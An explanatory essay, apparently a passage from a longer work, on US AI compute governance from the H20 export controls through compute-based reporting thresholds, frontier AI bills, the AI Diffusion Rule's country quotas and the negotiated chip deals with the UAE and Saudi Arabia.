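The H20 uses the same piece of silicon as the H100 with 41 percent fewer active cores, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Its TPP is 85 percent lower, so Nvidia must have slowed the remaining cores too. Switched-off circuits still count toward the chip's area, so disabling them lowers its density as well as its TPP. The H20 keeps the H100's full connection speed of 900 GB/s, which even the 2022 test would have allowed because it applied only to chips that also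 scored 4,800 or more for processing power.

Neither TPP nor density measures memory. Tom's Hardware lists the H20 with 96 gigabytes of memory that it can read at 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. This matters for inference, which means running a finished model. To write text, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each new token (a word or part of a word). When it serves few users at once, the reading takes longer than the arithmetic. If the weights fill 70 gigabytes, a single user could get at most 57 tokens a second from an H20 and 48 from an H100. That 19 percent advantage is close to the "over 20%" that SemiAnalysis gives for running language models. The advantage shrinks or disappears when many users share a chip or when prompts are long, because arithmetic then becomes the limit.

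Training is mostly arithmetic, and the 2023 test limited processing power much more effectively than its predecessor. The H800 had all of the H100's processing power, while the H20 had 15 percent. But training was already starting to involve more inference. Developers now have models generate training data for other models, and they use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Both require a great deal of inference. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that the controls had overlooked this.

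By spring 2025 China had about a million H20s, and its companies had ordered 1.3 million more, according to *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP). BIS had restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory sold separately in December 2024, but Chinese companies could still buy it attached to an H20. IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth as a third measure in the test. It also argued that large H20 clusters already violated the supercomputer control, which about 2,700 H20s in one place would trigger. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China.

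### For and against a limit on chips

A chip-level limit is comparatively easy to apply because a seller needs only the chip's data sheet and doesn't have to find out whether a cloud company in Shanghai has military customers. BIS had little trust in end-use checks in China, so this was a large part of the case for the limit. An early assessment in Lawfare concluded that the Biden administration had got the scope, scale and timing of the 2022 controls right, despite some flaws.

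A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as chips improve elsewhere. The H100 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, and the GB200 that followed it has about 17 times. A CSIS analyst who wrote about the controls in 2022 agreed in an interview with The Wire China that the aim was to limit China's future capacity, not to cripple it at once. That fits the policy of Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser. He wanted "as large a lead as possible" over China, whereas the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead.

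Thresholds can also become outdated. Consumer chips get faster every year and eventually cross a line that BIS drew for data centers, which is why the 2023 rule treats them separately. The H20 was a harder problem because the measure itself had become outdated. BIS promised to review its thresholds regularly. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* records a warning from Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, that if companies redesigned a chip to fit under a threshold, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But BIS took about a year to stop the A800, and H20s were on sale for at least as long. Faster changes would have made the limits more effective, but chip designers, who plan years ahead, would have found it harder to know what they could sell.

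In comments on the 2022 rule, some companies told BIS that they needed their Chinese customers because revenue from China funds the research that keeps them ahead of foreign competitors. The think tank CNAS (2023) warned that broad restrictions could damage the market dominance of US firms, which gives the United States its leverage over AI hardware. BIS did not dispute the cost to companies, but replied that it had kept the controls narrow and that commercial concerns "cannot deter" it from protecting national security.

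IFP has a better reply, which is that Nvidia could sell every chip it made. Making an H20 for China used factory capacity that could have made a chip for another buyer, so a lost Chinese sale didn't have to mean lost revenue. The argument is convincing for 2024 and 2025, when buyers were competing for Nvidia's output. It would be weaker in a slump, and it doesn't apply to a company such as AMD if it has unsold chips.

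Another objection was that China's military mostly uses older chips made in China, which US controls barely affect. BIS conceded that this might be true of some weapons, but maintained that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design advanced weapons need the best chips. It gave no estimate of how many chips such work takes. If the number is small, a limit on sales to the whole country will slow China's commercial AI companies far more than its weapons designers, who could probably get a few thousand chips some other way. The controls make more sense as a limit on large-scale AI development in general, which BIS also treated as a military concern.

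Critics also object that, even if demand elsewhere makes up for Nvidia's lost sales, Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia will pay Chinese suppliers to replace it. One commenter told BIS that the 2022 rule had already given Chinese materials suppliers a significant boost. BIS acknowledged the risk and said it would monitor it. Steinfeld (2025), in a law journal article that accepts the government's goals, argues that strengthening Chinese suppliers could defeat those goals. The same worry helped persuade the Trump administration to approve sales of the H200 to China in December 2025. However, McGuire compares Huawei's and Nvidia's chips and production in *China's AI Chip Deficit* and concludes that Huawei is falling further behind.

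## 2023 to 2026: reporting duties and safety rules tied to compute

A company in Texas needs no export license to buy H100s, so the controls on China told the US government little about clusters at home. President Biden tried to fill that gap with an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government survey industries that matter for national defense, and told the Commerce Department to require reports from two groups:

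- Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights from theft, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>.
- Owners of computing clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had, whether or not the owners developed models themselves. The machines had to be in one data center and on a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

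At peak speed, a cluster exactly at the second threshold would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the first.

### The cluster threshold in H100s

A cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers but only about 50,500 on 8-bit numbers, and the order didn't specify a bit length. At the "sparse" 8-bit speed that Nvidia advertises, about 25,000 are enough. The owner of 40,000 H100s could therefore have argued either way about whether it had to report. BIS had largely solved this problem about two weeks before the order, when it adopted TPP for its export rules.

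Probably no cluster met the threshold when Biden signed the order. Less than a year later, xAI was running 100,000 H100s at its first Colossus site in Memphis. By late November 2026, Colossus 2 had reached about 15 times the threshold at 16 bits and 29 times at 8 bits. At its peak 16-bit speed, it could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 19 hours. Newer chips also make the threshold easier to reach, since 20,000 GB200s are enough at 8 bits.

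This is less of a problem for a reporting duty than for a ban. A government that wants to know where the large clusters are loses little by hearing about more of them, as long as the forms are short.

### Two proposed rules

In September 2024 BIS proposed to turn the order's reporting duties into a quarterly survey. Companies would have reported any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and answered BIS's questions within 30 days. BIS clarified that the computing speed in the cluster threshold excludes gains from sparsity, and raised the network-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. It expected that no more than 15 companies would have to report.

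The Commerce Department had already proposed a rule for cloud companies in January 2024. At the time, a Chinese developer that couldn't buy H100s could still legally rent them in Virginia. The rule would have required US cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers and the people who own or control them. The cloud companies and resellers would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could then have restricted or banned accounts from particular customers or countries. Identity checks alone would have been weaker because a developer could rent through a company with no obvious connection to it.

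Commerce had finalized neither rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform because, they said, the order hindered innovation. Commerce could still survey industry under the Defense Production Act, but it no longer had instructions to ask about clusters. The identity checks had a separate basis in an order that Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended, and he left that order in place. BIS addressed cloud customers again in its November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies.

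Some senators had tried to put the cluster threshold into law, but Congress did not pass their bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It defined a "covered data center" by the same 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and a covered model by the same 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

### Training thresholds in law

State legislators kept the threshold for training runs but dropped the one for clusters. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced AI systems. The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, while the European Union's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup>.

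| Law | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks; safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | A public report with each new model; reports of serious safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger. Developers with revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
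| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10<sup>26</sup> | For developers with revenue over $500 million: a published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |

Under the EU law, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", but its developer can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it poses such a risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a model off the EU market.

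The American laws rely more on disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws in California, New York and Illinois center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. In California, a developer that crosses the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations has to explain how it manages the risks, but doesn't need permission to train or release the model.

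These thresholds apply to whoever develops the model. Oracle supplies OpenAI with the computing power at Stargate Abilene, so OpenAI has the duties for the models it trains there. Biden's order would also have required Oracle to report.

### Three bills in Congress

The federal government's approach was voluntary at first but has become more demanding. In June 2026 the White House invited developers to submit models for cybersecurity review before release, under an executive order described in King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

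The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares three bills that would go further: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The paper describes this as a change from earlier in the debate, when a draft called the Great American AI Act included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate model development.

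The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, revised it in November 2026 from a bill she had introduced in July with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how the system would work:

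- A "large" developer has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, had revenue above $50 million over three years, and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that time. It would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. A private verification organization, licensed by the government, would also assess whether its safeguards were good enough.

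The government's strongest power in the July version was to issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a developer whose model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at $10 million per violation per day.

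The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. SpaceXAI could presumably still train a model on Colossus 2 without approval, but would need it to sell access to the model. Independent organizations would do the checking, as under the FRONTIER Act.

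The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use. Testing before internal use matters because the owner of a large cluster can use a new model to speed up its own research long before the public sees it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

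It is also the only one of the three that could limit compute directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the input a regulator could most easily count. CAISI could perhaps limit the number of operations SpaceXAI uses on its next model, even if much of Colossus 2 then had to do other work. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

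The bill's sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, and Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking input on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months. If the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it would be about six times its present size by then.

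Leading AI companies have meanwhile proposed an industry body to oversee safety, and OpenAI's leaders have called for common limits on the technology.

### Why regulators count compute

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for regulating AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that large amounts of compute are detectable and countable, that governments can deny access to them, and that very few companies make the chips. Data and algorithms lack these advantages because anyone can copy them easily.

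Outside observers can detect data center buildings well, as Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2 show. It is much harder for them to see what the chips are doing, particularly when several companies share a site, so a regulator still needs the developer's records to know whether a training run has passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Before a model exists, a developer can get a usable estimate of its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their actual speed and the planned training time. A developer can't run safety tests that early. The threshold also leaves out nearly all developers, including university labs. If H100s run at 40 percent of their peak speed, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour.

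### Models that need less compute

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, a developer in October 2026 could match a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in October 2023 using about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below even the EU threshold. A thousand H100s could perform that many operations in a little over four months. The compute figure is rough, because their range of 5 to 14 months per halving gives anywhere between 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> and 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

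DeepSeek's V3 shows that this is a practical problem. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, yet CSIS considered V3 broadly comparable to the best US models of mid-2024.

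Defenders of thresholds can reply that efficiency gains also help the largest developers, so whoever uses the most compute will usually be the first to reach new, untested capabilities. This is a good reason to use compute to decide which models to examine early, but it does little to justify ignoring models below the threshold. If a level of hacking skill is dangerous, it remains dangerous when a small company reaches it three years later with a twentieth of the compute.

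A threshold therefore needs regular revision. The July text of the FRONTIER Act required the regulator to consider better algorithms when reviewing the 10<sup>26</sup> figure, but allowed only increases. This was odd because better algorithms are a reason to lower the figure. The reason to raise it is that cheaper hardware puts a larger number of harmless models above the threshold.

### Compute spent after training

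SB 53 and the House text count the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, which closes the most obvious gap. They don't count the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. A developer can often get better results by letting a model reason for longer, or by running it a hundred times on the same problem and keeping the best attempt, and none of that compute is added to the model's training total.

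Biden's cluster threshold would have been better suited to this shift because it was based on what the hardware could do, and the same chips can train a model or run thousands of copies of it. The US dropped this kind of reporting just as running models was becoming a larger part of how developers improve them.

### Training across several sites

The cluster threshold had a different weakness, because it counted only machines in a single data center. A company could put 60,000 H100s in each of two buildings 50 km apart, and neither site would reach 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second at 16 bits. Together they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under ten days at peak speed if the link between them were fast enough. Splitting training this way was already realistic in 2023, when Google reported that it had trained its largest Gemini model across multiple data centers.

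Slower links are a smaller obstacle than they used to be. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had separate groups of chips train their own copies of a model and combine the results only every few hundred steps. This cut communication by a factor of about 500 with little loss of quality, although their models were tiny compared with those trained on the largest clusters.

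Splitting a training run across sites does not avoid a threshold on the run's total operations, but it does make that total harder to check from outside, because inspectors would have to find every site and match its records to the run. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators could do this more easily than a regulator that had only satellite images and the developer's own statements.

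## October 2024 to May 2025: quotas for data centers abroad

The proposed reporting duties covered clusters in the United States. For clusters abroad, the US government relied on export licenses for individual sales, which gave it little control over how operators later ran their data centers. In October 2024 BIS began approving whole facilities, and three months later it set quotas for most of the world.

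### Approval for a whole data center

BIS already had a "validated end user" program, which let approved companies in China and India receive certain controlled goods without a license for each shipment. The October rule (Federal Register, 2024) opened the program to data centers in any country where advanced chips needed a license, except the D:5 countries. Operators in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, for example, became eligible.

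Applicants had to list their current and potential customers and disclose any business with organizations on US blacklists. They also had to describe their physical security, cybersecurity and rules for staff access, and say how much compute each use would take. The host country's government had to assure the United States that the operator would use the technology safely. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments then reviewed the application.

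An approved operator received a letter listing the goods it could import, and exporters could ship them to the named data centers without applying for a license each time. The list could cover nearly everything a data center needs, apart from military goods and a few other categories. The operator could not pass the chips on to another company in the same country.

BIS set conditions case by case. It could require the operator to admit US inspectors, keep out people working for blacklisted organizations, and limit the computing power it rented to customers from countries of concern. The operator had to report twice a year on its stock of chips, its customers and what they used the machines for. BIS would have known more about an approved data center in Abu Dhabi than about Colossus in Memphis, because the reporting rule for US clusters never took effect.

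BIS expected only about ten applications. The program was voluntary, and an operator that BIS turned down could still apply for ordinary licenses.

### Three groups of countries

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It introduced a license requirement for advanced chips to every country in the world, then eased that requirement by different amounts for three groups:

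- **Exempt allies:** in Europe, the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain and Italy; elsewhere, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in these 18 places or the United States could generally buy chips for use there without a license, after certifying that they would not pass them on to buyers outside the group.
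- **Embargoed countries:** the D:5 countries and Macau, for which BIS kept its existing restrictions.
- **The middle group:** everyone else, about 120 countries according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. It included Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore.

BIS exempted allies whose governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served US and allied interests. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were exempt.

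The location of a company's headquarters mattered as well as the location of its chips. A Polish company with a data center in Berlin would still have needed a license, although BIS would have presumed approval.

### Country quotas and small orders

BIS set a quota of 790 million TPP for each country in the middle group, covering all the chips it would license there from 2025 through 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, half as many as xAI already had at its first Colossus site. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its quota and refuse applications after that. Each application had to include a purchase order, which made it harder for a company to reserve part of a quota for chips it might never buy.

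A government could get up to twice the quota by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. Newer chips would use up a quota faster, because BIS counted total processing performance (TPP) rather than the number of chips. A GB200 has a TPP of about 40,000, so roughly 20,000 of them would have filled a standard quota.

An exception for small buyers let a company receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or roughly 1,700 advanced chips (SiliconANGLE, 2025), without a license. The seller had to ship directly to the company that would own the chips and get its written confirmation that it was still within the limit. The limit would have been enough for a university or a hospital group. The exception might also have appealed to smugglers, who could set up several companies and claim it for each.

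### Universal and national approval

A large operator could become a validated end user, and chips sent to it then did not count toward the country's quota, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains. The AI Diffusion Rule split the October 2024 data center program into two kinds of approval, both with extensive security requirements. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval.

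Universal approval was for companies with headquarters in the United States or an exempt ally. It would have let them build data centers anywhere outside the embargoed countries, within limits on how they spread their total AI computing power:

- no more than 25 percent outside the United States and the exempt allies;
- no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group;
- for US companies, no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

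A US company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it would have needed at least four countries to use its full allowance.

National approval was open to companies from any country outside the embargoed group. It had to be obtained country by country and came with a limit for each company in each country, which rose over time. The H100 figures here assume a TPP of 15,825 per chip, which turns every limit into a round number:

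| Period | Limit (million TPP) | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| October–December 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 2,690 | 170,000 |
| October–December 2026 | 4,273 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security meant these limits to stay about a year behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models. They would probably have fallen further behind. By late November 2026 Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, more than five times the limit for that quarter. If the largest site doubles in size every seven months, that gap is a lag of about 17 months. The comparison is imperfect, since one training run may not use all of Colossus 2.

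### Model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule also introduced the first US export control on model weights. BIS saw little point in controlling only the chips, because anyone who copies the weights gets the model without the cluster that trained it. The control covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations whose developers kept the weights private. Sending these weights abroad would have required a license, with a presumption of denial outside the exempt allies.

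US and allied companies could have used an exception to store their own model weights in any country outside the embargoed group, if they met security conditions. Users abroad could still have accessed the models over the internet.

BIS extended the control to models trained abroad on chips subject to US rules, much as the foreign direct product rule covers chips made abroad with US equipment. It also warned US cloud companies to be careful when training a very large model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company. If the parent company was outside the exempt group, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

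Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, were exempt. BIS judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of none trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Private models no more capable than the best open one were exempt too, because an adversary would have no reason to steal them. The control would therefore have covered fewer private models each time a better open model came out.

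### A 100,000-chip cluster in Poland

Suppose a company wants to install 100,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 1.58 billion, at a site near Warsaw. Its options depend mostly on where it is headquartered.

The company would need 59 years to collect its chips under the small-order exception. Ordinary licenses would work better, but they would allow at most 50,000 H100s, and that many only if no one else in Poland had used any of the quota. If the Polish government gave the necessary assurances, BIS could double the quota to 1.58 billion TPP. The cluster would then use nearly all of it, leaving almost nothing until 2028 for other Polish buyers that needed licenses.

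National approval is the most realistic route for a Polish company. The company could have 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and all 100,000 in the last quarter of the year. It would have to wait until the last quarter of 2026 for 100,000 GB200s instead, which have a total TPP of about 4 billion. It would also have to satisfy BIS about its security. Another Polish company that satisfied BIS could get the same allowance.

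An American company could seek universal approval, but because of the 7 percent limit, it would need the equivalent of at least 1.43 million H100s worldwide before it could put 100,000 in Poland. At the start of 2025, at most a handful of companies could have had that many. Colossus 2 alone would have been just large enough to meet that total in late November 2026.

The Polish company could also rent chips, for example from an American operator with universal approval. But if it used a US data center to train a private model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, it would need a license to send the weights to Poland, and BIS would probably refuse. Smaller models would not need this license.

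### The case for the rule

BIS argued that exporting advanced chips or models carried some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer was trustworthy and in an allied country. It again cited the reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. If BIS had added license requirements only where it found a problem, the subsidiaries could have avoided them by moving to another country. A worldwide requirement would have prevented that and shown BIS where large numbers of chips were going.

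The quotas were also meant to keep the most advanced training in the United States and close allies. Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies, limit leaks* (2025) reports that a senior White House official called the US lead in AI fragile. The White House (2025) said it was essential not to "offshore" the technology and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". BIS also expected that a delay in the spread of the largest clusters would give researchers time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards.

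These two purposes support different parts of the rule. The risk of diversion is a good reason to require inspections and security standards, but it does little to justify limits on an operator that already meets them. It also doesn't explain why a US company had to keep half its computing power in the United States. Those limits make sense only if it matters where advanced AI is located, for instance because a host government could seize a data center or because the United States wants to keep the industry and its influence at home.

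Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND, who had helped write the 2024 paper on governing AI through computing power, supported the approach as a way to use the US lead in chips to shape where and how securely other countries build data centers. The AI developer Anthropic also backed the rule in April 2025, but wanted a lower limit for small orders to make smuggling harder. It also proposed letting middle-group countries with good security obtain more chips through agreements between governments. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the controls, which would have held back some of its foreign competitors.

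### Objections from companies and allies

Nvidia criticized the rule the day it appeared. Its vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret, according to heise online's *New export restrictions*. He argued that it would give bureaucrats control over how American companies design and sell ordinary computers worldwide. By contrast, Nvidia credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundation for US success in AI.

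The complaint about ordinary computers was exaggerated. The worldwide requirement applied to the chips in entry 3A090.a, and BIS made separate exceptions for smaller orders and most consumer chips. The complaint about secrecy was fairer, because BIS used its exemption from advance notice to issue a rule affecting almost every country. It also set May 15 as both the comment deadline and the start of compliance.

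Other technology companies worried about their customers. An industry council whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and TSMC warned that more restrictions could disrupt supply chains and scare off partners, heise online reports. Trade associations for chipmakers and chip equipment makers also complained to Biden, according to Virtualization Review (2025).

Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, predicted that the rule would shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80 percent and give it to Chinese competitors. Epoch AI's ownership estimates suggest that 80 percent was far too high. Five US companies, including Oracle, held 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024, and none of them would have faced a quota at home. Oracle still had a particular reason to object, because the limits of 7 and 25 percent were shares of a company's total computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft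 could have put many more chips in the same country than a smaller rival.

The European Commission objected to the division of the EU. Two of its senior members, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that European purchases of American chips were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Polish government protested at being in the middle group. Poland is a NATO member that buys American weapons, and the rule's explanatory text did not specify which of the two criteria Poland had not met. National quotas were also awkward in the EU's single market, where a company in Warsaw can normally buy from a supplier in Frankfurt as easily as from one in Kraków.

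Critics also expected countries to look for other chip suppliers, as CRN Asia's *NVIDIA believes AI Diffusion ruling is misguided* notes. In 2025 this was mostly a long-term danger, because Chinese companies could not have replaced many American chips soon, as McGuire's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia suggests. The quotas ran only through 2027, but a government planning a national AI industry has to think further ahead. If it expected Washington to decide every few years how much computing power it could have, it had a reason to support another supplier even while that supplier's chips were worse.

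BIS could answer that countries in the middle group would still have had access to American AI over the internet. That access would have been enough for a hospital or a bank, but not for a government that wanted to control the computers its economy depended on.

### From announcement to rescission

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The department promised a replacement rule.

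The replacement took a year and a half. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Meanwhile, the administration handled large exports through individually negotiated licenses. The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, and companies could not be sure which parts still mattered. Morrison Foerster points out that some parts of the rule repeated older BIS guidance.

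Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the Commerce Department had followed the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. GAO answered on May 12, 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted. The planned rescission did not yet count as a rule because Commerce had not taken the formal steps to carry it out.

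The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took those steps on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that introduced licenses for renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS removed the worldwide license requirement and the control on model weights, but kept an exception that lets private companies outside the embargoed countries develop, manufacture and store advanced chips without a license.

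Poland is not among the countries for which the November rule requires a license. The company near Warsaw could now buy all 100,000 H100s without one, unless it had a Chinese parent company or the seller knew that the company would rent more than about 760 of them to Chinese customers.

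## May 2025 to autumn 2026: licenses by negotiation

On May 15, 2025, two days after the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, President Trump attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives the campus's planned capacity as 5 gigawatts and calls it the largest such project outside the United States. Chips for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had needed a US license since 2023 and still did. With no quota in force, the two governments negotiated how many chips the country could buy. The administration also negotiated sales to China, separately for each chip model, and asked for a share of the proceeds.

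### The Gulf agreements

G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, leads the campus project. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank joined it for the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. The partners expected to switch on the first 200 megawatts in 2026, using Nvidia's GB300s. TrendForce estimated that a server with 72 of these chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so 200 megawatts would run about 100,000 chips, according to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025). At that rate the full campus would hold 2.5 million. The AI Diffusion Rule's standard quota would have allowed the whole country about 20,000 GB200s through 2027, although approved US operators could have brought in more.

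Press reports in May 2025 described a framework for exporting up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year to the UAE, with about a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. By July the Commerce Department no longer planned to approve G42's share, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025).

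The department changed its mind in November 2025 and authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Those chips would use about 68 megawatts, or a third of the first phase's capacity. Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund had launched in May, got the same allowance. Humain's first announced order was for 18,000 GB300s, and it hoped to install several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years. Microsoft had separate licenses to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s to its own data centers in the UAE. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), that is only about 7,500 GB200s.

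The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States and to prevent diversion. It also agreed to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The AI Diffusion Rule had a similar aim in requiring US companies with universal approval to keep half their computing power in the United States. In June 2025, US officials still had not decided what security conditions to attach to the chips or how to enforce the agreement, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*.

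When Commerce approved the sales to G42 and Humain, it said only that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Outsiders can't tell whether those requirements are stricter than the ones in the 2024 data center program. Because the bargaining was private, the administration could ask for investments that would have looked strange in a published rule, but other governments had little idea what they would have to offer for the same treatment.

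By early December 2026, G42's data center company, Khazna, had finished the two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts but was only starting to test their power, cooling and other systems before normal use (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). Colossus 2 in Memphis already had six times as much capacity.

The rest of the plan is changing because of the war with Iran. The UAE is rethinking where and how to build, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that several smaller, fortified sites will replace the single campus, which Iran had named as a target. The United States now has to consider the risk of attack as well as the concerns about theft and diversion that led to the AI Diffusion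 Rule.

### The H20 and the 15 percent

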